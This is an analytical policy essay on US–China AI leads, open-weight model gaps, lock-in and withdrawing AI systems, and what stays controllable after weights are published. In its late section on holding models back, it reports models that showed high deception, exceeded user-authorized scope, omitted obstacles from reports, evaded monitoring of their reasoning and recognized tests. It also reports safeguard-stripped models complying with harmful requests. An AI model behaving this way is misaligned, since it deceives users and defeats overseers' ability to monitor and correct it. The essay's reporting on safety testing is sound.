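Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, takes an open model's score on a broad index of tests and finds when a publicly available closed model first reached that score. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, and the UK AI Security Institute, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, make similar comparisons for hacking skills. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of the tasks the models can handle. The research group Epoch AI tracks Chinese models as well as open ones,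 and the AI Futures Project gives an overall judgment about the United States and China.

| Who is behind | What the figure covers | Gap in months | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro | General ability, December 2026 | 3 | Raschka |
| Best American open model, Amazon's Ergo | General ability, December 2026 | 6 | Raschka |
| Open models | General ability, average for early 2026 | 4 | Epoch AI |
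| Open models | Length of tasks, 2026 | 4.4 | Mozilla |
| Best open model, GLM-5.3 | Hacking, October 2026 | 6 to 7 | Barry |
| Two slightly older open models | Hacking | 4 to 7 | AISI |
| Chinese models | General ability, average since 2023 | 7 | Epoch AI |
| China | Overall judgment, August 2026 | 4 to 8 | AI Futures Project |
| China, if American development halted | Time needed to catch up | About 12 | AI Futures Project |

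Some of the differences come from timing. When the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, the model was 64 days behind by Raschka's measure. By December 3 it was 93 days behind, although neither Kimi nor the model it matched had changed. The gap grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. Three earlier flagship open models were between 71 and 130 days behind at launch, with no clear trend. Since models rarely have equal scores, the measured gap also depends on whether analysts compare a follower with the next model above it or the next one below. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 prefers to fit smooth curves to both groups and compare those.

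The choice of test matters even more. Moonshot's earlier model, Kimi K3, was about three months behind in general ability at launch, but it scored only 32.2% on a British and American government test of hacking, while the top American models averaged 76.2%, as Shen (2026) reports in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. Open models are not always weaker at hacking than at other tasks. The US standards agency NIST found that another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, was similar to an American model from December 2025 in general ability and to a newer one, from February 2026, in hacking.

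Developers can also tune their models to well-known tests. *How far behind are open models?* examines 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private questions. The private tests probably give a better idea of how the models would do on unfamiliar work.

A gap can look tiny when measured in points instead of months. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) describes a Stanford report that put the difference between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7%. That could still mean a lag of several months, because even a small improvement in scores can take that long. Measurements based on public models also leave out whatever companies keep private, so the real gap between the countries could be larger or smaller.

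Unlike the other figures, the 12-month figure estimates how long China would take to catch up during an American halt. If China could match the American pace without copying, it would close a lead of four to eight months in four to eight months. The AI Futures Project expects it to take about a year because a halt would leave Chinese companies with less to copy. This implies that China would advance at between a third and two-thirds of the American speed. The estimate is one group's judgment, published with its proposals after less than a week of work, so a government should not treat it as a precise measure of how long it could halt before losing the lead.

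### Why a lead in models fades

A company that is behind can learn from one that is ahead without paying for all the failed experiments. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines how much this helps companies that have about a tenth of the leaders' computing power, as many Chinese developers do.

A developer that has fallen behind can catch up by reproducing the leader's methods, which it can learn from published papers, conversations between researchers or newly hired staff. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI introduced the first reasoning model, several companies followed with their own within months, in some cases using several times less computing power for training. But staff and ideas also move to the leader, and a company that knows exactly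 what to do still has to train a model, which might take three months.

Another way to catch up is distillation, which here means training a model on the outputs of a better one. Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, including Moonshot, of doing this with its Claude models. Epoch AI notes that about 4 billion tokens, or fragments of text, were enough to distill the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 into smaller ones, and that one of the accused companies may have collected 100 billion from Claude. A distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on a mathematics competition test, not far below the original's 79.8%, but one with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9%. Epoch tentatively concludes that distillation can save a follower several times its computing power, but probably not ten times.

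Theft could erase a lead much faster. According to the AI Futures Project, American companies are far from being able to protect their systems against a hostile state, so China might obtain a very advanced model almost as soon as an American company built it. If companies used a slowdown to improve their security, the United States might even end up with a larger lead at the most dangerous levels of capability. But if their security stayed poor, the slowdown would give thieves more time.

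Falling costs also help a country that has lost its lead in AI models, because it can soon run models as capable as the ones that overtook it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the best models from a year or less before.

Copying brings a follower closer to the leader but cannot put it in front. A former leader could also use these methods, however. If American companies fell behind after a pause, they could study Chinese papers, hire researchers and learn from Chinese models, especially any with published weights. They would also have far more computing power than Chinese companies have today. Losing first place in models for a few months therefore looks recoverable, as long as the new leader keeps releasing its best work and the old one keeps its advantage in chips.

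### The lead in chips is larger and slower to change

Computing power is much more unevenly distributed than model quality. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. Epoch AI projects that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce less than 4% as much computing power in 2026 as the American company Nvidia. Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips, and each is much weaker. Its best chip performs about half as well as one that Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

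Epoch expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030, despite Huawei's ambitious plan for improving them. Huawei is mainly short of high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and supply it with data. If it used only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even smuggling in ten times as much of this memory as China could make that year would raise Huawei's output to only about 11% of Nvidia's. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* makes very generous assumptions about how many chips Huawei can produce and still finds the company's output falling from 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2% in 2027.

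This lead may not last. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* found that the performance gap between the best Western and Chinese chips had shrunk from about tenfold in 2018 to threefold. Epoch's later work projects that the gap will grow to about 17.5-fold in 2027, although the two analyses measure performance differently. Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad or smuggle them in. By Epoch's median estimate, smuggled chips made up about a third of China's AI computing power by the end of 2025. China also produces more energy than the United States, which TIME notes could become critical if China obtained enough chips to use that energy.

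Much of the American advantage depends on export controls and foreign suppliers, neither of which would change simply because American developers trained new models more slowly. A country can also have an excellent model but lack the computing capacity to provide it to many people. Three days after Moonshot introduced Kimi K3, it had to stop accepting new subscribers because it lacked the capacity to serve them (Krywko, 2026, *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*).

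### The lead in use

The benefits of AI also depend on how many people and organizations use it well. According to a JPMorganChase report, the United States is betting on the most capable models, while China is betting on wide adoption and on building AI into physical systems. If China's bet is right, a country could lose the lead in models for a while and still gain more from AI than its rivals.

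Some historical evidence supports this view. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argued that countries rose more by spreading general-purpose technologies through their economies than by dominating new industries. In the late 19th century, Germany led in chemicals, but the United States was better at spreading new machine tools and manufacturing methods and became the leading economy. Spreading a technology widely takes a long time. The economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied 15 technologies across 166 countries and found that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after their invention, though newer technologies spread faster.

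A lead in using AI is therefore hard for a rival to take quickly, but also slow to rebuild. A pause on training stronger models would do this lead little harm at first if companies could still sell existing ones. Banning businesses from using AI would harm it sooner, because workers would stop learning to use AI and companies would put off reorganizing around it.

### Could a lead grow on its own?

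Some advantages may compound. Companies with the best models earn more, which lets them buy more chips and train better models. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) adds that closed developers may be able to train models directly on feedback from their many users. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies together earn only about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. The share of the world's AI computing power owned by five American companies also rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI.

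So far, these advantages have not produced a steadily growing gap between models. Epoch guesses, with low confidence, that the overall compute gap has stayed about the same, and that this is why the capability gap has too. AISI found that the gap in hacking has narrowed, from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months.

The most serious argument that a lead could be permanent is that AI systems could do more and more of the research that improves AI. A company with better models and more chips to run them on would then progress faster than its rivals. In April 2026, Epoch AI judged that this effect was perhaps noticeable but not decisive, and expected that to change within a few years.

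Even a constant gap in months would mean more if progress sped up. Suppose someone could measure capability on a single scale, and that a rival always stays T months behind. If capability doubles every D months, the leader is ahead by a factor of

2^(T/D).

If capabilities double every year, a leader six months ahead is about 1.4 times as capable as its rival. If they double every month, it is 64 times as capable. The lead is six months in both cases, but in the second the leader has much longer, relative to the pace of progress, to use its advantage.

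In 2025, Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought argued that if AI and robots let growth keep accelerating, a country with an early lead could economically outgrow the rest of the world without conquering anyone. When two economies grow exponentially at the same rate, the larger one stays ahead by the same proportion. With accelerating growth, its proportional lead would widen, and other countries might never catch up.

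For a lead to become permanent, growth has to keep accelerating even though factories, power plants and experiments take time. Rivals also have to fail to steal or reproduce the crucial systems, and the leader has to keep control of them. None of these is certain, and weak security makes it especially doubtful that rivals will fail. But the argument for a permanent lead is strong enough that a government should not assume countries that fall behind will still catch up quickly, as they have in the past, once AI does most AI research.

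The AI Futures Project wants to slow down most when AI is rapidly improving itself, because it thinks the danger is greatest then and that more capable systems could help with safety. If Davidson is right, this is also when a lost lead would be hardest to regain, which is awkward for supporters of a pause.

### What happened to earlier leads?

The American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted about four years. The United States tested its first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union followed in August 1949. American intelligence had considered mid-1953 the most likely date. Spies had passed on details of the American design, and the first Soviet bomb was close to a copy of it. The United States tested a full hydrogen bomb in 1952, and the Soviet Union tested its own three years later.

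The United States never regained its monopoly on nuclear weapons, but it remained able to build weapons as good as anyone else's. The nuclear case suggests that a determined state can quickly reproduce a secret technology once it knows the technology works. It is weaker evidence about the disadvantages of coming second in AI. A second nuclear power could deter the first with a much smaller arsenal, but nobody knows whether a slightly weaker AI system would offer similar protection.

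Memory chips are a better parallel for the hardware behind AI. American companies created the market for dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), the main working memory of computers, and led it through the 1970s. By the mid-1980s Japanese companies had most of the market because they invested heavily and made fewer defective chips. Intel, which had sold the first commercially successful DRAM chip in 1970, left the business in 1985. Japan then lost the lead to South Korea. Samsung started making DRAM in 1983 and became the largest producer about a decade later, partly by continuing to invest when demand was weak. Japan's last large DRAM maker went bankrupt in 2012, and the American company Micron bought it.

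Micron has remained a serious competitor, but in four decades the United States has not regained first place in memory. It did regain the largest share of the overall world chip market by the early 1990s, mainly through other products such as microprocessors. A country can thus recover without regaining the lead it lost. But the loss in memory still matters because AI chips depend heavily on memory from two Korean companies, Samsung and SK Hynix.

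Intel later lost a second lead. It had made the world's most advanced processors for decades, but problems with one new manufacturing process delayed large-scale production by about three years, until 2019. By then Taiwan's TSMC, with large orders from Apple and other customers, had moved ahead. In 2021 Intel promised to regain the lead by 2025. It started large-scale production with its most advanced process around the end of 2025, but Epoch AI still expects TSMC to make the processors in Nvidia's next two generations of AI chips. Intel at least had the factories and engineers to keep trying. GlobalFoundries, another American manufacturer, gave up developing the most advanced processes in 2018 and has not returned.

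Research on business competition also finds that the first company to enter a market often doesn't keep its lead. A 1993 study of 50 product categories by Peter Golder and Gerard Tellis found that nearly half of the pioneering companies had failed. Companies that became leaders early in a category's growth had entered it an average of 13 years after the pioneer. These were mostly consumer products, so the numbers don't apply to AI, but the reasons first movers keep or lose their lead may. Marvin Lieberman and David Montgomery argued in 1988 that a first mover keeps its advantage when it can protect its knowledge, secure scarce resources or make it hard for customers to switch. A leader in AI may be able to secure scarce chips, but knowledge about models has been hard to protect.

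Keun Lee and Franco Malerba (2017) studied how countries overtook one another in industries including memory chips, mobile phones and steel. They found that newcomers caught up when a new technology, a change in demand or a new government policy gave them an opening and the established leaders responded badly. A long pause in AI could provide such an opening, but only if rivals were able to use it. At present, a shortage of chips limits what Chinese companies can do.

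### What would a pause put at risk?

The AI Futures Project's estimates give a rough idea of how a pause would affect the American lead in models. If China kept advancing at a steady rate and would catch up after 12 months, a three-month pause would cut the lead by a quarter, from 4–8 months to 3–6 months. A six-month pause would leave 2–4 months, and a year-long pause would leave no lead. The 12-month limit on delay in Gan's scenario has the same basis.

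The United States might lose more of its lead in the early months than this suggests, because Chinese companies could keep learning from existing American models until the supply of new ideas ran out. If training a new model takes three months, as in Epoch's example, American developers would also have to resume about nine months into the year to have one ready before China caught up. To end the pause in time, a government would need to know how good China's unreleased models were, which public tests cannot measure.

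A pause of a few months would put some of the lead at risk, and with a pause of a year the United States could lose first place in models. History and the recent pattern of copying suggest that American companies could compete for first place again, perhaps within a year or two, as long as they kept their chips, staff and income. But if a rival became the first to automate AI research during the pause, even a gap of a few months might be permanent.

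A pause of several years could do the kind of damage seen in memory chips. Investors might stop paying for data centers, suppliers might build factories elsewhere, and researchers might leave or choose other careers. The Next Web (2026) reports that the number of AI scholars moving to the United States has already fallen by 89% since 2017, with most of the drop in the last year. If companies could keep selling their existing models, they would have income to pay for chips and staff, but customers might eventually prefer better foreign models.

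The ability to compete in AI matters more than first place and is harder to rebuild. A country that is far behind in the chips and equipment needed to run AI cannot simply decide to speed up again. *Stack battles* (2026), from the European think tank Bruegel, considers Europe unlikely to catch up with the United States and China in this hardware, even though European researchers can read the same papers and download the same open models as everyone else.

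## Can AI be withdrawn once people depend on it?

Restraint carries a lasting risk of losing a lead, but if regulators wait, people may come to depend on AI systems before anyone knows what harm the systems do. So far, organizations have replaced one AI model with another within months, and sometimes within days. Few have tried to stop using AI altogether for a task they relied on it to do. That is probably harder, especially once people have lost the skills to do the work themselves.

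### Collingridge's dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that people can easily change a technology while it is new, but don't yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so. He also wrote that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

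Collingridge mentioned an early British royal commission that thought the most serious problem with motor cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads. A more diligent commission might not have done much better. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, explains that a new technology is still changing, and that its effects become evident only as people deploy it widely and build social and economic life around it. Using a technology to learn its effects can therefore make people dependent on it, which makes it hard to act on what they learn.

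One of Collingridge's own cases was a vicious circle in energy planning that he called the "hedging circle". Planners worried mainly about failing to meet demand, so they made generous forecasts and built enough power stations to match. Consumers responded to the plentiful supply by using more energy, which seemed to confirm the forecasts and justify more power stations. Meanwhile, investing in efficiency looked like the riskier choice.

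A similar circle could form around AI in medicine. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, because within five years AI would read scans better than radiologists. Medical schools ignored the advice, and hospitals still need radiologists. If the schools had followed it, a shortage of radiologists would have made hospitals depend on AI whether or not it was good enough, and training replacements would have taken about a decade.

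Collingridge's remedy was to rely less on forecasts and to prefer decisions whose mistakes show up quickly and are cheap to correct. Genus and Stirling explain that this means keeping several technical options available and choosing the one with the lowest fixed costs if nobody knows what a correction would cost. Collingridge distrusted projects with long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and specialized infrastructure. His examples included nuclear power, high-rise housing and the Space Shuttle. He accepted that smaller and more flexible projects might lose economies of scale.

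By these standards, a large AI data center is a very inflexible investment, while a monthly subscription to a chatbot is a flexible one. But a company may still struggle to give up the chatbot if it has dismissed the people who used to do the work.

Genus and Stirling complain that people often cite the dilemma without engaging with the rest of Collingridge's argument. Collingridge also warned that competition narrows the options people consider and that experts tend to be too optimistic about technologies they work on. In the 1930s, the findings of one leading authority, Kehoe, determined an official limit for lead exposure that turned out to be wrong. AI policy has a similar weakness because the companies that build the most capable models also know the most about them.

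Their main criticism is that Collingridge didn't explain how to identify the people a technology affects, or how those people could influence decisions against powerful opponents. He thought learning by trial and error required interest groups to share power, each with a veto. Vetoes might prevent some rash commitments, but they can also block corrections, just as they can block changes to entrenched rules.

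### Why is a technology hard to give up?

Once a firm has paid to adopt an AI system, keeping it can be rational even if the firm would not buy it again. Suppose a firm spends $2 million reorganizing its work around a system that saves it $500,000 a year, then discovers that the system's errors cost it $400,000 a year. The firm would probably not have spent $2 million to save $100,000 a year. But the $2 million is gone, and going back to the old way of working would cost more, so the firm keeps the system.

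People also lose skills they stop using. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied doctors at four Polish clinics who had begun using AI to help them find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. Before the clinics introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients. Afterward, when the same clinics examined patients without AI, the figure was 22.4%. The study wasn't a randomized trial, so other changes, such as a heavier workload, may explain part of the drop. But it compared only the three months before the clinics introduced AI with the three months after, which suggests that dependence can develop quickly.

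Products built to work with an AI model also make it harder to withdraw. Most instructions to a model are in ordinary language, so people can often reuse them with a different supplier's model. Replacing the software that connects a model to an organization's records takes more work, and the new model may need its own security approval. An organization that gives up AI entirely may also have to replace other companies' products that depend on it.

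Finally, users and owners defend technologies that benefit them, much as license holders may defend a rule that keeps out competitors. In August 2025, investors and technology executives launched Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million to support candidates who favor light regulation of AI. Ordinary users' attachment can matter as much as money, as OpenAI learned that same month.

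### The dispute over lock-in

Economists disagree about how often these forces leave society with an inferior technology. Paul David argued in 1985 that the QWERTY keyboard was one such technology. Typists learned the layout because employers had QWERTY typewriters, and employers bought those typewriters because typists knew the layout. August Dvorak patented a rival layout in 1936, but it never caught on, even though US Navy experiments had suggested that retraining typists would pay for itself within ten days of full-time work. David noted that converting typewriters had become cheap, while retraining typists had become expensive. If AI follows this pattern, the software will be easier to replace than people's habits.

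W. Brian Arthur modeled the general process in 1989. Suppose some customers naturally prefer technology A and others prefer B, but each also benefits when more people use the same technology. Write a for how much more a customer who prefers A values it when the two have equally many users, r for the value of each additional user, and m and n for the numbers who have already chosen A and B. This customer will choose B if

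n − m > a ÷ r.

Suppose some customers value A by 10 more than B (a = 10), and each existing user adds 0.1 to a technology's value (r = 0.1). Even these customers will choose B once it leads by more than 100 users. From then on everyone chooses B, and its lead keeps growing. Chance differences among the first customers can therefore decide which technology wins, and the winner may not be the one that would have served everyone best.

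Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in 1990 that the keyboard story was largely a fable. They found the Navy experiments badly flawed and noted that Dvorak had probably been involved in them. In a better-controlled government study from 1956, typists retrained on Dvorak's keyboard needed more than 25 days of practice, at four hours a day, to match their old QWERTY speed. Liebowitz and Margolis also argued that if a rival technology is much better, its owner can profit by helping customers switch.

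In 1995 Liebowitz and Margolis distinguished choices that people regret only in hindsight from choices that people could have known were worse at the time and could feasibly have avoided. They argued that only the second kind shows that a market has failed, and they found little evidence that it was common. They are probably right about QWERTY. But Collingridge was concerned with the first kind, in which people sensibly adopt something and learn about the harm later.

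The argument about profit is also weaker when a technology harms people other than its users. A better keyboard benefits the typist who buys it, so a company can profit by selling it to her. If a company's AI system makes fraud easier or weakens the country's defenses against cyberattacks, the company may have little reason to pay for a safer one. A competitive market could therefore replace AI products that serve their users badly but keep ones that harm other people.

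In Arthur's terms, r may be low for the choice between AI models, because a person gains little from others using the same one. It may be higher for the choice of whether to use AI at all, because a worker whose colleagues all use AI has to keep up with their pace and handle the extra material they produce. It may therefore be easy to replace one model with another even as AI in general becomes harder to give up.

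### Replacing one model with another

The table compares several attempts to withdraw AI. In the first three, the users kept using AI and changed only the model.

| Attempt | How long it took or lasted | What took its place | What had no replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI removes GPT-4o from ChatGPT, 2025 | Reversed for paying users within days | GPT-5 | GPT-4o's way of talking |
| OpenAI removes GPT-4o again, 2026 | Two weeks after the announcement | Newer models with adjustable styles | Some users' attachment to GPT-4o |
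| US Defense Department drops Claude, 2026 | February to early October | Models from OpenAI, xAI and Google | Nothing that officials reported |
| New York City schools block ChatGPT, 2023 | Lifted after four months | Schoolwork without it | Control over use outside school |
| New York and Los Angeles schools ban student use of generative AI, 2026 | Announced in September | Teaching without it | Control over use outside school |

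When OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, it removed GPT-4o and other older models from ChatGPT. Many users protested. Some relied on GPT-4o for creative work, while others said they had lost a friend. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days, even though GPT-5 was more capable by most measures.

On February 13, 2026, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again, and this time the removal lasted despite more protests. By then, only 0.1% of users were still choosing GPT-4o on a given day, according to OpenAI, though that meant hundreds of thousands of people. Newer models also let people adjust how warm or enthusiastic the responses were. OpenAI could enforce the decision because it had never published GPT-4o's weights.

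An earlier withdrawal was easier. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering, and started reversing it three days later. Few people objected, probably because they had not had time to get used to the update and the previous version was still available.

The US Defense Department had a harder time replacing Claude, Anthropic's family of models. Anthropic wanted its contract to restrict the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous lethal weapons. The department insisted on the right to use it for all lawful purposes, and in February 2026 it designated the company a supply chain risk. Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) reports that military analysts had been using Claude to examine intelligence data through a system called Maven.

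The department missed its end-of-August deadline for removing all Anthropic products because Claude was part of so many systems, according to 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, a Korean news report based on the BBC's. On September 10 the department's technology chief, Emil Michael, told reporters that the move was about 90% complete and that Maven had switched months earlier. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes him saying that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found xAI's Grok much faster. An appeals court upheld the blacklisting later in September, according to Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). By October 5 the department had stopped using Claude.

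Shyam Sankar, the technology chief of Palantir, which runs Maven, said the change had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Both Sankar and Michael had reasons to make the transition sound easy. Vincent also spoke to an official who, using Claude at home, could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. The official blamed the department's platform, which didn't let staff build AI agents or connect the AI to their email, so the comparison doesn't show that the replacement models were worse.

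Michael admitted that relying on a single model had been a mistake, whatever the merits of the dispute, and Collingridge would have agreed. But having several suppliers protects a user only against problems with one of them. If all AI models had the same dangerous flaw, or if analysts had forgotten how to sort intelligence without AI, switching from Claude to ChatGPT would not help. The department never tried to do the work without AI, so its experience is poor evidence of whether it could.

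### Giving up AI in a task

School bans are closer to a real test. New York City blocked ChatGPT on school devices and networks in January 2023, weeks after its release, and lifted the block in May. The chancellor said the schools had reacted out of fear and overlooked the technology's potential. In September 2026 the city banned generative AI again, this time for elementary and middle school students, while Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students, as Education Week reported in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (2026).

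Schools can still replace AI in the classroom fairly easily, because most teachers have taught without it and can set handwritten or oral work. Homework is harder to control, because students have their own phones and companies have added AI to search engines and word processors that schools use for other purposes. In a decade, many teachers may never have planned lessons without AI, and a ban would then require retraining them. It is too early to know how well the 2026 bans are working.

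Italy's four-week block of ChatGPT in 2023 provides some evidence of how workers cope when AI is withdrawn. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared the output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days after the block, then recovered. Use of tools to bypass the block also rose, so some programmers may have recovered by continuing to use ChatGPT instead of learning to work without it. ChatGPT was only four months old then, and far less capable than the agents programmers use today, so withdrawing AI would probably be more disruptive now.

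Companies can sometimes undo decisions about AI if they act quickly. In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice system. The workers' union said calls were increasing. In August the bank reversed the cuts and admitted it had been wrong to think it no longer needed the staff. The mistake was visible within weeks, while the bank could still keep people who knew the job. It would have been much harder to correct after several years, when those workers had moved on and nobody had trained replacements.

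This suggests that an organization could follow Collingridge's advice by having some staff regularly work without AI, to keep them in practice, and by testing whether it could manage if the AI became unavailable. This would reduce efficiency somewhat but make AI much easier to withdraw. A company that keeps spare staff may lose business to one that doesn't, so governments may need to require these measures for essential services such as hospitals and power grids.

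### Holding a model back before release

A developer can avoid most of these costs by correcting a model before anyone depends on it. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to add to ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (Prokerala, 2026) adds that the model fell short in staying within what users had authorized and in telling them what work it had done.

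Customers lost very little when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. They could still use GPT-6 Astra, released that same month, and OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on November 17, 50 days after confirming the decision. The successor scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026). No organization had to retrain staff or rebuild software, because none had used GPT-6.1 Astra.

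Testing also led to a fix in GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) from SecureBio, an outside testing group, describes a test of whether the model would help people evade screening meant to prevent biological misuse. An early version rarely refused when a separate layer of filters was switched off. SecureBio reported this on October 30, and a week later OpenAI supplied updated versions, including one that refused every request in the test. The weakness was in a backup protection, since the versions with all their safeguards switched on had refused throughout, but it was easy to fix before release.

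It is less clear that the delay solved the problems that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes the safety report that OpenAI published with the new model. GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. It was also better at evading monitoring of its written reasoning in some tests, and showed more signs of recognizing when it was being tested. These comparisons are with GPT-6 Astra, so GPT-6.2 Astra may still be an improvement on the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. But a model that recognizes tests may behave better in them than in use, in which case holding it back for testing would reveal less.

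OpenAI held back one version of a product, which is much easier than giving up a capability. GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model it released that met its own "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. Shelving a model will be harder if the company has no acceptable predecessor to keep selling, or if a competitor is about to release something similar.

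## What can still be undone after model weights are published?

OpenAI could shelve GPT-6.1 Astra because it had not published the weights. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, no one can withdraw the model, but governments and companies can still influence how people use it and how much damage misuse does.

### How publishing differs from offering a model online

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to let any foreign person use two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all its customers worldwide, as Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. If Anthropic had published the weights, no government order could have cut off access worldwide. The table shows what else a developer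 loses by publishing weights.

| What the developer wants to do | If it offers the model online | If it has published the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Correct a flaw | Update the model for everyone | Release a new version and hope people switch |
| Detect misuse | Monitor requests | Rely on reports from other people |
| Stop a dangerous user | Close the account | Ask the police or a hosting company to act |
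| Keep safeguards in place | Maintain them on its own servers | Nothing, since users can remove them |
| Withdraw the model | Switch it off | Delete its own copy |

Users can remove safeguards because they can alter the model itself. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) concludes that current rules are not equipped for the resulting risks. In September 2026, Anthropic researchers tested a version of the Chinese open model GLM-5.3 with its safety restrictions removed, and it complied with every harmful request they made.

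In April 2024, Microsoft researchers released a model called WizardLM-2, then deleted it a few hours later because they had missed a required test for toxic output. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reports that several people had already downloaded the model and posted it again on GitHub and Hugging Face, two popular sites for sharing software and models. Featherless, a commercial hosting service, lists a modified copy from May 2024. The copies probably did little damage, since the missing test was for toxicity and WizardLM-2 is weak by current standards. But a developer that found a much more dangerous flaw within hours of a release couldn't recall the model either.

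### What can governments and companies still control?

Websites that host models can remove them. In early October 2026, Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose creator had advertised it for cyberattacks. However, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) found that similar models were still available. In July the site hosted more than 6,500 models labelled as having had their safeguards removed. Hugging Face forbids models designed for hacking, but people remove safeguards for other reasons too, and the company has not explained which of these models it allows.

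Stricter hosts would make these models harder to find but would not eliminate them. Pirate Face's *Turn AI into torrents that live forever* offers open models as torrents, which people download from one another's computers, and says the links "can never be taken down". That is an exaggeration, because a torrent stops working once nobody shares the file, but no single company can remove it. Taking models off the main sites is still useful because, although a skilled criminal can remove safeguards without help, a less skilled one may depend on finding a version that somebody else has altered.

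A government could also require cloud companies to cut off customers who use open models for crime, since some of these models need specialized hardware that many users rent. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that firms providing access to models are often in the best position to address misuse. But models that run on a consumer graphics card catch up with the best ones within about a year, so cloud companies may not control access to a given level of capability for longer than that.

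People who misuse a published model can still be prosecuted, because hacking and fraud are crimes whatever tools the criminal uses. But punishment comes after the harm and deters only people who think the police can reach them. Governments can also put legal duties on intermediaries. A proposal mentioned in a Lawfare article would make companies liable for hosting Chinese models. This could affect large American hosts but would do little to stop people from sharing the weights by torrent.

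Finally, society can fix the weaknesses that a model might exploit. Richard Horne, head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said in November 2026 that AI was helping people find and fix software flaws faster than ever. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand flaws in a month. Other weaknesses take much longer to fix. Developing and distributing a vaccine against a new virus, for example, takes months at best.

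### Does a model become safer as it ages?

Published model weights do not deteriorate. In Pindyck's model, they would be like a pollutant with a decay rate of zero. A published model does lose much of its value as businesses, and criminals who want the best tools, switch to better ones. But if it could help someone make a biological weapon in 2026, it could give the same help in 2036, when it would look primitive and cost much less to run. People can also improve an old model with further training or better software.

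The harm an old model can do falls only if the world becomes less vulnerable to it. This can happen in cybersecurity. In Anthropic's September tests, GLM-5.3 wrote working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. Such attacks usually fail against people who have installed the fixes, so the model should become less dangerous as more people update their browsers. In biology, there may be no such improvement unless governments pay for it.

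Once a more dangerous open model is available, recalling an older one would achieve little even if it were possible. The most important decision is therefore whether to publish a model with a dangerous capability that no earlier open model had.

### OpenAI's tests before an open release

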